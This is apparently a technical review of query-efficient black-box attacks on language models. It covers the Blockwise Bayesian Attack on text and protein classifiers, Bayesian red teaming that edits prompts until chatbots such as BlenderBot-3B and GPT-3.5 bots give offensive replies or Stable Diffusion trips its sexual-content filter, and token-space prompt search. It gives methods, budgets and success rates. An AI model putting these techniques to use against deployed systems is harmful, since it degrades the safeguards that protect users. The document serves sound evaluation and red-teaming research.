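For proteins, Lee, Moon and colleagues built the substitution sets from measurements of how much, on average, exchanging one amino acid for another affects a protein's activity. An amino acid could replace another if the two were similar enough by this measure. The only baseline, TextFooler, had a success rate of 83.8% at the first level of labels, 85.8% at the second and 89.6% at the third, using between 538 and 619 queries. BBA reached at least 99.8% at every level with fewer than 300 queries.

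The block-size test described earlier used the six main enzyme classes as labels. These are its full results, including the effect of post-optimisation:

| Positions per block | Attack success rate | Queries to first success | Queries in all | Changed at first success | Changed after post-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 186 | 428 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 137 | 315 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
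| 10 | 99.6% | 107 | 272 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 105 | 293 | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 86 | 326 | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| 80 | 100% | 57 | 403 | 25.1% | 2.6% |

Blocks of 80 succeed in the fewest queries but change the most. On a protein of average length, they leave about 103 changes, compared with 14 for blocks of two. Post-optimisation reduces the 103 to about 11, but it needs another 346 queries, which offsets the queries saved in the search.

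The total number of queries is lowest with blocks of ten positions, where neither phase needs very many. Lee, Moon and colleagues used 20 for their main protein experiments, even though ten would have taken 21 fewer queries and left fewer changes, while failing on one more protein. They evidently did not tune the block size to minimise queries. They published no equivalent table for text, so the best block size for text is unknown.

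The test also shows how much the modification rates in the main results depend on post-optimisation. With blocks of 20, BBA had changed 9.3% of positions when it first succeeded, about three times TextFooler's 3.0%. Post-optimisation then reduced this to 2.3%. TextFooler had no such phase, but one would be easy to add. It changed about 12 positions per protein, and restoring them one at a time, as HQA-Attack does with words, would take at most 78 queries. TextFooler would still need more queries than BBA and succeed less often, but its modification rate might be as low.

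### Running time

BBA spends time between queries fitting the surrogate and choosing texts, so it could use fewer queries than another attack and still be slower. Lee, Moon and colleagues therefore timed BBA and PWWS against the large version of XLNet on Yelp. BBA consistently found adversarial texts sooner, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without exact figures. In the same setting, BBA averaged 485 queries and PWWS averaged 1,107.

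This choice of victim model favours BBA, because saving queries saves more time when the network is large and slow to run. With a small LSTM that runs almost instantly, the surrogate's computation would make up more of the total time, and the result could be different. Comparing against PWWS also favours BBA, since PWWS used about twice as many queries as TextFooler on the long reviews. For a remote service that charges per query or limits the rate of requests, however, the number of queries matters more than the surrogate's computing time.

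### How much the surrogate contributes

BBA differs from the greedy attacks in several ways, any of which could explain part of its advantage. It can change a word more than once, start from random combinations, work block by block, choose its queries with a Gaussian process and refine the result.

The evaluation of BBA lacks a test without the surrogate. Such a test would keep the blocks, the random starting texts and the rule that new candidates are one change away from the best text, but pick those candidates at random. Lee, Moon and colleagues compared different ways of filling a batch of queries, but the surrogate guided all of them. Wan and colleagues ran a similar test on graphs, and on one of their datasets the staged search without a surrogate did as well as the full attack.

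Their query counts suggest that such a control would matter most on short texts. Without post-optimisation, BBA averaged 25 queries on Movie Review against BERT and 17 against the LSTM, including the random starting texts. An 18-word sentence fits into a single block, so a random start can change most of its words at once and may fool the classifier before the surrogate has much data. On AG's News, where BBA averaged 124 queries against BERT, the surrogate had more opportunity to help.

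The comparison also lacks more thorough searches without a surrogate, such as beam search. Yoo and colleagues found that beam search beat PWWS-style greedy search by about eight points on short film reviews with WordNet substitutes, so some of BBA's advantage over PWWS may come from trying more combinations. PSO is the only baseline that searches combinations properly, and it needs a very large number of queries.

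Lee, Moon and colleagues set the post-optimisation budget, N_post, separately for each dataset, victim model and baseline, which raises another question about fairness. On Yelp, for example, they set it to 20 against TextFooler and 200 against PWWS. A higher value means more queries and fewer changes, so it can be set to beat a given baseline on both measures. The paper does not explain how they chose the values. If they used results on the same 500 texts, the comparisons make BBA look slightly better than it is.

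One experiment, on IMDB with BERT and WordNet substitutes, reduces this concern. Lee, Moon and colleagues varied N_post from 0 to 200 and plotted the modification rate against the number of queries. BBA reached the modification rate of PWWS with fewer queries, so its advantage there did not depend on one well-chosen value of N_post. The choice of N_post does not affect the success rates, because post-optimisation begins only after the attack has succeeded.

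### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

In one of the paper's examples, a Yelp customer calls a massage "the best massage that I've ever had". BBA changed "best massage" to "allright massaging", which changed BERT's prediction from positive to negative. The customer is still glad to have tried the place, so "negative" is probably wrong. But "all right" is much weaker praise than "best", so a classifier's confidence that the review is positive should fall.

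Other examples have similar problems. In an MNLI hypothesis, "doesn't make a difference" became "doesn't make a dispute", which changes the meaning. In an IMDB review, "decent movie" became "honest movie". The change from "paper" to "journals" in a QNLI sentence does little harm.

These errors are systematic. A search that maximises the attack score favours substitutes that make the text read more like another class, and a substitute that changes the meaning does this. If the set for "best" contains nine good synonyms and "allright", the search tends to select "allright". A better search will find such flaws in the substitution sets more reliably.

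Human evaluations confirm that this problem is common in word-substitution attacks. Annotators agreed with the original label on only 72% of the texts that Zang and colleagues made with HowNet and PSO. In a separate 2020 paper, Morris and colleagues examined texts from TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The changes often failed to preserve meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened TextFooler's similarity limits to match what people accepted, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) includes this stricter version as a separate attack in its benchmark. BBA used TextFooler's original limits, so its success rate under the stricter ones is unknown.

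Lee, Moon and colleagues partly controlled for poor synonyms by having BBA and each baseline choose from the same substitutes, and BBA usually changed fewer words. In the massage example, TextFooler also replaced "best" with "alright", and it made the text ungrammatical in several other places. The experiments are therefore a reasonably fair comparison of search methods. They are weaker evidence of how often the classifiers make real mistakes, and the paper has no human ratings that could settle this.

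The controls also do not cover the texts on which only BBA succeeded. On AG's News with BERT, BBA changed 17.8% of the words on average over its 363 successes, but 14.0% over the 262 that it shared with PWWS. The other 101 texts must have had about 28% of their words changed, or roughly 11 words in a news item of average length. The same calculation for the LSTM gives about 28%. BBA's 20-point lead over PWWS depends on these heavily changed texts. With so many imperfect synonyms, some of them may no longer be clearly about their original topic.

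An altered protein sequence may not keep its original function. The substitution sets rely on average effects, and an exchange that is usually harmless can disable an enzyme if it occurs where the reaction takes place. In one example from Lee, Moon and colleagues, BBA made the classifier label a non-enzyme as an enzyme by changing three amino acids, while TextFooler changed 11. One of BBA's three changes replaced isoleucine, which repels water, with arginine, which carries an electric charge. A handful of substitutions is unlikely to turn an arbitrary protein into an enzyme, so the new label is probably wrong. When the attack makes the classifier label an enzyme as a non-enzyme, the new label could be correct because the changes could have disabled the enzyme, and only a laboratory test could show whether they did.

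### A later test with 100 queries

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, ran BBA as a baseline for an attack of their own. They allowed it 100 queries per text, whereas Lee, Moon and colleagues had allowed thousands in some settings. The other baselines included DeepWordBug, which alters characters inside important words, and TextBugger, which looks for important sentences and then changes words in them. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack, the two label-only methods, also took part. These are the attack success rates against BERT:

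| Attack (100 queries) | Movie Review | AG's News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.8% | 23.5% | 27.7% | 16.5% |
| TextBugger | 45.9% | 27.6% | 45.9% | 13.6% |
| LeapAttack | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| BBA | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |

BBA's success rate on IMDB is less than half the rate Lee, Moon and colleagues reported. The budget of 100 queries explains much of the drop. A 240-word review has six blocks, and with four substitutes per word, BBA would use all its queries before finishing the first block. The two papers may also have used different substitution sets and limits on the number of changes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

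The ranking of the attacks still supports the original claim for long texts. BBA was clearly the best of the six on IMDB, and it led there against an LSTM and a convolutional network too. On Movie Review, it was about level with the label-only attacks, which use less of the classifier's output. BBA came first in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and victim model. TextBugger beat it in three others, one on AG's News and two on Yelp. However, TextBugger's three Yelp figures are the same as its Movie Review figures in a different order. If this is a copying error, BBA may have come first in nine.

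SEP-Attack itself did better than all of them with only ten queries, reaching 70.2% on Movie Review and 99.1% on IMDB. It first searches for adversarial texts on four other classifiers trained for the same task, then sends only the most promising ones to the victim model. This works because different classifiers often make the same mistakes. Unlike BBA, SEP-Attack requires suitable classifiers other than the victim. When an attacker has them, BBA is at a large disadvantage because its search starts with no information about the victim model.

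**Defended classifiers.** Liu and colleagues also attacked a version of BERT trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip. BBA's success rate fell from 40.5% to 30.0% on AG's News, but only from 45.4% to 45.2% on IMDB. Against SHIELD, a defence that combines several expert predictors and adds randomness, BBA reached 39.2% on AG's News and 37.8% on IMDB. If the randomness makes the scores vary from query to query, it could mislead BBA especially, because BBA's prior on noise variance favours values near zero.

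On 100 Yelp reviews, BBA succeeded on 58.7% against Alibaba's commercial sentiment service and 30.9% against Google's. Among label-only attacks, LeapAttack reached 59.8% and 29.9%, and HQA-Attack 55.4% and 37.1%. With so few reviews, a difference of one or two points means little, and there is no sign in these results that BBA has an advantage over label-only attacks.

### Later attacks and current language models

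Many later papers on reducing the number of queries do not use BBA as a baseline. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared their attack with PWWS, TextFooler and, on IMDB, a random sampler. They argued that Bayesian attacks on images would not carry over easily to text because text is discrete, but they did not discuss BBA, which had come out the year before.

BufferSearch records how much each substitute lowered the true class's score in earlier texts and uses a statistical test to skip those that seldom help. This reduced the number of queries by an average of 32.6%. BBA fits a new surrogate for every text, so it has to relearn that a particular synonym for "excellent" works well. The two methods could be combined, for example by using these records to set the surrogate's prior mean.

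BBA's record rests mainly on its original experiments, because two later papers on related attacks did not use it as a baseline. Guo and colleagues, whose 2026 label-only attack is also designed for small query budgets, used TextBugger and TextFooler as their score-based baselines. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), which directly addresses the problem of meaning, compared its attack with TextFooler and BAE.

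A brief literature search found no test of BBA against a current language model used as a classifier. Liu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, but only with SEP-Attack and two similar methods. SEP-Attack changed Llama's answer on 65.0% of Yelp reviews and 38.7% of AG's News items, so word substitution can work against such models.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which classified short texts by sentiment or emotion. Its method also prepares candidates on a separate model, and with five queries per text it succeeded on about 69% of texts in both datasets. The paper treats the two models as label-only because they return an answer without class probabilities. BBA cannot run in that setting because it needs those probabilities to compute the attack score it models. Some language-model services do return probabilities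 for the words they generate, and a tester could use those of the class names as scores.

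## Bayesian red teaming of generative models

The attacks on classifiers start from one input and stop when a changed version of it gets the wrong label. Before developers release a chatbot, their testers look for many different inputs that make it behave badly, because they can learn little about where it is weak from a single offensive reply. This search is called red teaming. Lee, Lee and colleagues adapted Bayesian optimisation to it and named the method Bayesian red teaming (BRT).

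In one example, a user asks the research chatbot BlenderBot-3B, "What do you think of our group? What are your first impressions?" The chatbot calls it a great group. BRT replaces three words to get "What would you think of our group? What are your own reactions?", and the chatbot replies that it would think they were "a bunch of nerds". Unlike an adversarial example, an edited question in red teaming does not have to keep its original meaning, because only the reply matters.

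### Many failures under one budget

A test case is a text t that the tester sends to the victim model. A separate classifier then scores the exchange, and this score f(t) lies between −1 and 1. The test case is positive if f(t) is above zero, which means that the classifier considers the result offensive. With T for the set of test cases sent, T⁺ for the positive ones and N for the query budget, the task is to

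maximise |T⁺| subject to |T| = N and Self-BLEU(T⁺) ≤ D

where the vertical bars stand for the number of texts in a set. Without the limit D, a search could find one question that provokes an insult and then send thousands of slight variations of it.

Self-BLEU measures how alike the texts in a set are. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many words and short phrases of a text also occur in some reference texts. Self-BLEU uses each text's own companions as the references:

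Self-BLEU(V) = average, over every text t in V, of BLEU(t, V without t)

A low Self-BLEU score means the wording is varied. Lee, Lee and colleagues count single words and pairs of neighbouring words. "What is your favourite movie" and "what is your favourite word" share four of their five words and three of their four pairs, so each scores √(0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77 against the other, or 77 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. A larger set gives each text more chances of a match, which raises the score. To compare methods that find different numbers of positives, the researchers compute Self-BLEU on 100 randomly drawn positive texts and average the result over 100 draws.

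Self-BLEU measures only overlap in wording. "What film do you like best" scores close to zero against "what is your favourite movie", although the two questions mean much the same. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) generated instructions for testing robots that were much more varied in wording than those in existing benchmarks, but it found about the same diversity of meaning, because all the instructions described the same tasks. A low Self-BLEU therefore does not show that a tester has found many different weaknesses.

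### The penalised objective

BRT combines the two aims in a single value for each candidate:

V(t) = f(t) − λ g(t)

Here g(t) is the Self-BLEU of the positive texts found so far with t added, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises similarity. Only f needs a surrogate, because only f requires a query. The tester can compute g for any candidate from the positive texts already found.

The Gaussian process therefore models only f, with mean μ(t) and variance σ²(t). V has mean μ(t) − λ g(t) and the same variance, since subtracting a known number adds no uncertainty. Both go into the formula for expected improvement as before. Keeping g out of the surrogate also means that old records stay valid, whereas records of V would go out of date whenever the search found a new positive and g changed. To save time, BRT replaces g with the candidate's BLEU score against a sample of up to 500 positives.

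Expected improvement also needs a score to beat, and the best score so far would be a poor choice here. If one test case had scored 0.9, a new one with a score of 0.3 would count as no improvement, although the two add equally to the number of positives. BRT therefore caps each earlier score at zero:

V* = max over earlier test cases tᵢ of [ min(f(tᵢ), 0) − λ g(tᵢ) ]

A candidate that the surrogate expects to be positive can now beat V* as long as it is not too similar to the texts already found. (The algorithm listings in the paper print a plus sign before λ, which contradicts both this definition and the objective.)

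After each batch of ten queries, BRT adjusts λ based on the Self-BLEU of its positives. It multiplies λ by 1.01 if the Self-BLEU is above D, and divides λ by 1.01 if it is more than one point below D.

Suppose candidate A has a predicted score of 0.30 and an overlap of 0.60 with the earlier positives, while candidate B has a predicted score of 0.20 and an overlap of 0.35. At λ = 0.3, their values are 0.12 and 0.095, so with equal uncertainty BRT prefers A. The order reverses once λ passes 0.4, which takes 29 consecutive batches above the limit, or 290 queries. That is slow for a search of a few hundred queries but fast enough for one of 20,000. The adaptive rule kept to the limit in a test against fixed values of λ, with a comparable success rate. It lets the tester state the diversity they want instead of guessing λ.

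In the main chatbot experiments, Lee, Lee and colleagues set D just below the Self-BLEU of the methods they compared BRT with, so BRT's greater diversity is partly a result of that setting. The meaningful comparison is how many positives BRT finds while staying within the limit D.

### A surrogate for whole sentences

The Blockwise Bayesian Attack can compare texts position by position because all its candidates are versions of one text. The questions in a red-teaming pool differ in length and their positions don't correspond, so BRT compares sentence embeddings instead. Like TextFooler, it uses a sentence encoder, which turns each text into an embedding of several hundred numbers. The Gaussian process takes these numbers as input, with a separate length-scale for each, so a reply to one question about marriage can inform the prediction for another.

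The paper prints the kernel as

k(t, t′) = σ_f² exp( Σᵢ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|^ν / βᵢ )

where cᵢ and c′ᵢ are the i-th numbers for the two texts, βᵢ is the length-scale and ν controls smoothness. A minus sign appears to be missing. For two identical texts, the sum is zero and the kernel equals σ_f². For two texts whose sum is 0.69, the printed formula gives 2σ_f², which means a correlation of 2, and no correlation can exceed 1. With a minus sign before the sum, the correlation is 0.5 and falls as the texts become less alike, as it should. Even then, the formula is not the general form of the Matérn kernel that the paper names. The experiments used a ready-made Gaussian process from the BoTorch library, so the misprint presumably did not affect the results.

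BRT may work in so many dimensions because it only has to rank texts that are in the pool or differ from a pool text by a few words, rather than search the whole embedding space, and because many of these texts resemble each other.

To limit computation, BRT fits the surrogate to at most 1,000 records, which it selects by the same farthest-point method as the Blockwise Bayesian Attack. On one graphics card, with a pool of everyday conversation, a run of 20,000 queries took three hours without editing and 13 hours with it.

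### Selecting and editing

The simpler version of BRT only selects texts from a pool, so it cannot find failures that are not already there. It queries 50 random texts, fits the surrogate, and then repeatedly picks the unused texts with the highest expected improvement.

The editing version can also replace up to three words in each text it selects. For every word, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context, suggests up to 40 replacements, and BRT keeps those with the same part of speech. A 12-word question then has about 14 million versions with exactly three replacements, and a pool can hold a million questions. BRT divides this search between two Gaussian processes:

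1. The selector scores the unedited texts in the pool. Its task is to predict the best score that a text could reach after editing.
2. The editor scores individual edited texts. For each text that the selector picks, it finds the single replacement with the highest expected improvement, makes it, and repeats this until it has made three.
3. BRT sends the final version to the victim model and gives the score to both surrogates. The editor stores it with the edited text, and the selector stores it with the original.

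For the 12-word question, the editor evaluates at most about 1,440 versions to choose one query. However, the selector learns from the score an edit reached, which may be well below the best possible score. A promising question can therefore get a low score early in the search, when the editor has little data, and the selector may then avoid similar questions.

Both versions can also add an offensiveness score for the input itself to the selector's features. A classifier can compute this score without querying the victim model. Across four pools, its correlation with the score for the whole exchange ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, so it provides some information about the reply, but not enough to replace the search.

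### Results against BlenderBot-3B

Lee, Lee and colleagues compared BRT with four other methods. One picked texts from the pool at random, and another sent the texts with the most offensive wording. The other two came from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). The few-shot generator shows a language model five texts from the pool, favouring those that led to offensive exchanges, and has it write another. The fine-tuned generator trains a language model on the positive texts in the pool and samples new texts from it.

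The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that were positive. Language models wrote the questions in the Bloom and OPT pools, and the ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues pools contain everyday conversation. The Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) pool comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

| Method | Bloom | OPT | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
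| Random | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| BRT, selection | 10.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 7.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
| BRT, selection with offensiveness | 12.4 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
| Few-shot generator (OPT-1.3B) | 7.4 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 12.0 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| BRT, editing | 39.1 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |
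| BRT, editing with offensiveness | 41.2 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 40.2 | 66.4 |

On the Bloom pool, random queries found about 160 positives, BRT with selection about 2,060 and BRT with editing about 7,820. The fine-tuned generator found about 2,400, but its 20,000 queries do not include those needed to train it. Training requires the victim model's replies to the whole pool of a million texts, so the generator used about 1,020,000 queries in total, 51 times as many as BRT. Its texts were also more alike, with a Self-BLEU of 58.9 compared with 48.6 for BRT with editing.

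Selection found few positives in the two conversation pools because there were few to find. ConvAI2 has about 116,000 texts, and if 1.1% of them are positive, it contains only about 1,280 positives. Even a perfect search could therefore find positives with at most 6.4% of 20,000 queries. Selection reached 4.3%, finding roughly two-thirds of the pool's positives with a sixth of the queries needed to try every text. Editing did much better mainly because it was not limited to texts in the pool.

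The OPT pool shows a weakness of the surrogate. Selection found 11.4% there, far below the 41.5% from ranking the texts by offensiveness. Adding the offensiveness score raised BRT to 52.5%, so the search had evidently missed a simple and useful pattern when it used the embeddings alone. Against another chatbot, GODEL-large, selection without that score reached 40.8% on the same pool, and the reason for such a large difference is unclear.

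The experiments did not include a version that edits texts at random, so they do not show how much of the gain from editing comes from the larger search space and how much from the surrogates' choices.

### Inoffensive inputs and other victims

In the chatbot experiments, the classifier reads the user's text and the reply together, so an offensive question can cause it to flag the exchange even if the chatbot answers politely. To test for less obvious failures, Lee, Lee and colleagues removed the offensive inputs from the pools and filtered the generated texts in the same way.

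BRT with editing and the offensiveness score still succeeded on 15.6% of queries from the filtered Bloom pool, compared with 5.4% for the fine-tuned generator. On the filtered ConvAI2 pool, the rates were 21.2% and 7.8%. BRT's rate on the Bloom pool was 41.2% before filtering, so many of its earlier successes probably depended on offensive wording in the input. But it was still nearly three times as successful as the fine-tuned generator, which suggests that it did not rely only on such wording.

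The researchers repeated this test on GODEL-large, but the generator results they report are identical to those for BlenderBot-3B. This looks like a copying error, so only the comparison with ranking is usable. On the filtered Bloom pool, selection with the offensiveness score succeeded on 13.0% of queries, compared with 5.1% for ranking.

**Chatbots based on GPT-3.5.** With 5,000 queries from the BAD pool, the results against two of OpenAI's example chatbots were as follows:

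| Method | Marv | Friend chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.5% | 10.7% |
| BRT, selection | 76.3% | 40.4% |
| Ranking by offensiveness | 85.4% | 40.8% |
| BRT, selection with offensiveness | 88.1% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned generator | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| BRT, editing | 82.8% | 64.2% |

Marv is a sarcastic chatbot, so rude replies are easy to provoke. Ranking the inputs once, without learning from the replies, came within three percentage points of the best version of BRT there, a difference of about 135 positives in 5,000 queries. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs for this experiment. Against Friend chat, where random queries succeeded less often, BRT with editing found more than 1.5 times as many positives as ranking did.

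Ranking by offensiveness did worse than random choice in a test where the classifier scored only the output. Each method could look up GPT-3's stored continuations for 10,000 of 100,000 text openings. Random choice found toxic continuations for 34.1% of the openings it chose, and ranking for 24.0%. BRT with selection reached 50.6%, or 59.1% when it also used the offensiveness score. Ranking's success against chatbots may therefore come partly from a classifier that also scores the input.

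BRT also worked on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Editing triggered a filter for sexual content on 71.3% of 5,000 queries, compared with 47.9% for the fine-tuned generator and 5.5% for random choice.

### An automatic classifier as judge

BRT searches for high scores from a classifier, so it can also find texts that the classifier misjudges. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this on ConvAI2 by drawing 500 test cases from each of three methods and asking three people to vote on each exchange.

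| Out of 500 test cases | Few-shot generator | Fine-tuned generator | BRT, editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive according to people | 48 | 48 | 186 |
| Offensive according to the classifier | 55 | 89 | 224 |
| Offensive according to both | 21 | 25 | 131 |
| Precision | 38.2% | 28.1% | 58.5% |
| False-positive rate | 7.5% | 14.2% | 29.6% |

Precision is the share of the exchanges marked offensive by the classifier that people also found offensive. BRT had the highest precision, and the researchers concluded that it did not severely exploit the classifier's errors. But precision depends on how many offensive exchanges there are, and BRT had almost four times as many as the generators. The false-positive rate, calculated here from the same counts, is the share of the exchanges people found acceptable that the classifier marked as offensive. It was two to four times as high for BRT as for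 the generators, as one would expect if the search partly exploited the classifier's errors.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why this matters. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the classifier reports will on average be

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the classifier recognises and FPR is its false-positive rate. For BRT, people's votes give α = 37.2%, TPR = 70.4% and FPR = 29.6%, so the formula returns the classifier's 44.8%. Two methods with the same α can get different reported rates if the classifier makes different errors on their texts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each method and each victim model.

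The human votes strengthen the main result. BRT had 2.5 times as many positives as the fine-tuned generator by the classifier's labels, and 3.9 times as many by the human votes. However, this check covers only one pool and one chatbot. The votes also don't measure severity, so "a bunch of nerds" can count as much as a serious threat.

### Limits of the pool and the early victims

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that BRT only searches for word replacements in a given set of prompts. With at most three replacements, BRT can change the topic of a short question, but it cannot turn the question into a long document or a conversation in which the user builds up pressure over several turns. BRT will miss any weakness that appears only in such cases, regardless of the query budget. The pools consist mostly of questions and casual remarks, so the results provide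 little evidence about tasks such as writing code.

Every victim in the experiments dates from 2023 or earlier, and offensive replies were fairly common in some of them. Even so, a search on the Bloom pool often started without any positives, since 50 random queries contain none about two-thirds of the time if 0.8% of texts are positive. BRT could still learn from the classifier's graded scores, because an exchange with a score of −0.2 is closer to offensive than one with −0.9. If a chatbot refuses almost every bad request, however, its exchanges might all receive nearly identical low scores. This would create much the same problem for the surrogate as in the label-only attacks on images.

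### Later red teaming and equal budgets

Most later work on automated red teaming trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. Other researchers use quality-diversity search, a form of evolutionary search. It keeps an archive of varied solutions, alters or combines some of them, and updates the archive with the results (*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, 2025).

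These approaches face the same trade-off between success and diversity as BRT. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, say that earlier methods usually achieve only one of the two. *DiveR-CT* (2024) says that reinforcement learning loses diversity and that quality-diversity methods need experts to design the archive's categories.

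Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *Active Attacks* by training victim models on the prompts each method had found, then testing them against attacks from all the methods. Averaged over four small open models, victims withstood 81.5% of attacks after training on prompts from REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, 82.9% with a method that added a reward for novelty, and 91.0% with one designed to sample many kinds of successful prompts. Their own method raised the average to 99.7% by retraining the victim during the search, so that prompts already found stopped earning a reward and the attacker had to look for different ones. BRT's Self-BLEU penalty has a similar purpose but acts only on wording, though it can be used when the victim can't be retrained.

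A brief search of preprints found no comparison of BRT with reinforcement learning or quality-diversity search at equal query budgets. The two lines of research have largely developed separately. For example, *RedRFT* (2025) lists Bayesian optimisation among the gradient-free methods but benchmarks only methods that fine-tune an attacker by reinforcement learning. Published success rates cannot replace a direct comparison because they are often defined differently. BRT's rate is the share of single queries that succeed, while many papers count a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attempt with a 1% chance of success has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

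Two papers from 2026 compare learned with random selection at equal budgets. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the safety training of three open models with 10,000 trials each. Learned selection succeeded 1.3 to 5.1 times as often as random selection.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to BRT because it also fits a Gaussian process to text embeddings. It looks for wrong answers rather than offensive replies, and its surrogate starts from the results of earlier evaluations of other models. The method either picks questions from a pool or gives a language model a few examples that the surrogate predicts will cause errors and asks it to write a harder one. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly, with 100 evaluations per run.

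| Source of the questions | General reasoning | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Pool, chosen with the surrogate | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| Written without examples | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Written from random examples | 22.3 | 6.3 |
| Written from examples chosen with the surrogate | 40.3 | 27.7 |

The last two rows use the same instructions and language model and differ only in the choice of examples, the kind of control that BRT's evaluation lacks. Choosing examples with the surrogate nearly doubled the failure rate on general reasoning and more than quadrupled it on mathematics. The same method found errors in 15.4% and 20.5% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% for questions written without examples.

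The random baselines had no access to the earlier evaluations, so part of the surrogate's advantage comes from that extra data rather than from learning during the search. The surrogate also picked less varied questions from the pool than random selection did. The judge was imperfect here too. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of the generated questions by hand and found that the language model that wrote them had answered eight (10%) incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also wrong on seven of those eight and gave the same wrong answer on five, so such errors can hide real failures as well as create false ones.

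## Searching for prompts through word embeddings

BBA and BRT both start from existing texts. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) instead build a prompt from scratch. They choose a behaviour, such as drawing a lizard, and search for a few tokens that make a generative model do it. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that these models process as units.

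A generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the search averages over five outputs. If R₁ to R₅ are the outputs for one prompt, and ℓ is a loss that is low when an output shows the chosen behaviour, the task is to

minimise [ ℓ(R₁) + ℓ(R₂) + … + ℓ(R₅) ] / 5

over all prompts made of permitted tokens. In the main experiments a prompt has only four tokens, but the vocabulary has about 50,000, which gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts. A kernel that counts differing positions, like BBA's, would help little here, because nearly all of these prompts differ from each other at all four positions.

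### Token space projection

Maus and colleagues search among word embeddings:

1. Pick a point in the embedding space. Each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so a point for four tokens consists of 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers.
2. Replace each group of 768 numbers with the nearest permitted token.
3. Send the resulting prompt to the victim model and average the loss over five outputs.
4. Pass the average to the search method, which picks the next point.

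The second step is the token space projection. With e for one group of 768 numbers and g(t) for the embedding of token t,

proj(e) = the permitted token t that minimises ‖g(t) − e‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the ordinary straight-line distance. The search method handles only numbers, while the victim model receives ordinary text. Banning words is also easy, because the projection simply lands on the nearest token that remains.

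The search needs only query access to the victim model, because the embeddings can come from a different model. In the image experiments, however, the embeddings came from the same type of CLIP text encoder that the victim, Stable Diffusion 1.5, uses to process prompts, so they suited this victim unusually well.

The disadvantage is that many points give the same prompt. Suppose an embedding had one number instead of 768, and three tokens lay at 0, 1 and 3. Every point below 0.5 would project to the first token, every point between 0.5 and 2 to the second, and every point above 2 to the third. Moving from 0.6 to 1.9 would leave the prompt unchanged, but moving from 0.49 to 0.51 would change it. Apart from the randomness of the outputs, the objective is constant within each region and jumps at the borders.

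A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits the scores badly when all the points in a region of the embedding space give the same prompt. The kernel assigns a low correlation to the scores of distant points in the same region, so the search may query the same prompt again even though its score is already known. The kernel also assigns a correlation close to 1 to neighbouring points on opposite sides of a border, which give different prompts. If their scores differ sharply, the Gaussian process has to treat the jump as noise or shorten its length-scales, and shorter length-scales make every score less informative about the points around it.

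### TuRBO: searching inside a box

The 3,072 dimensions are also far too many for ordinary Bayesian optimisation, so Maus and colleagues used TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation), which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019. TuRBO searches only within a box, the trust region, centred on the best point so far. The size of the box depends on how the search is going:

- After a set number of improvements in a row, TuRBO doubles the side length, up to a maximum.
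- After a set number of failures in a row, it halves the side length.
- If the side length falls below a minimum, it restarts the search.

Halving every side of a box in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The queries then lie close enough together for earlier scores to help predict the scores of new points. BBA has a similar effect by changing one block of words at a time.

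If the box shrinks until it lies inside a single region, the projection maps every point in it to the same prompt. A new query can then look like an improvement only if the victim model happens to produce better outputs for that prompt. Most queries will fail, so the box will shrink further, and TuRBO will restart after using many queries on one prompt. Maus and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

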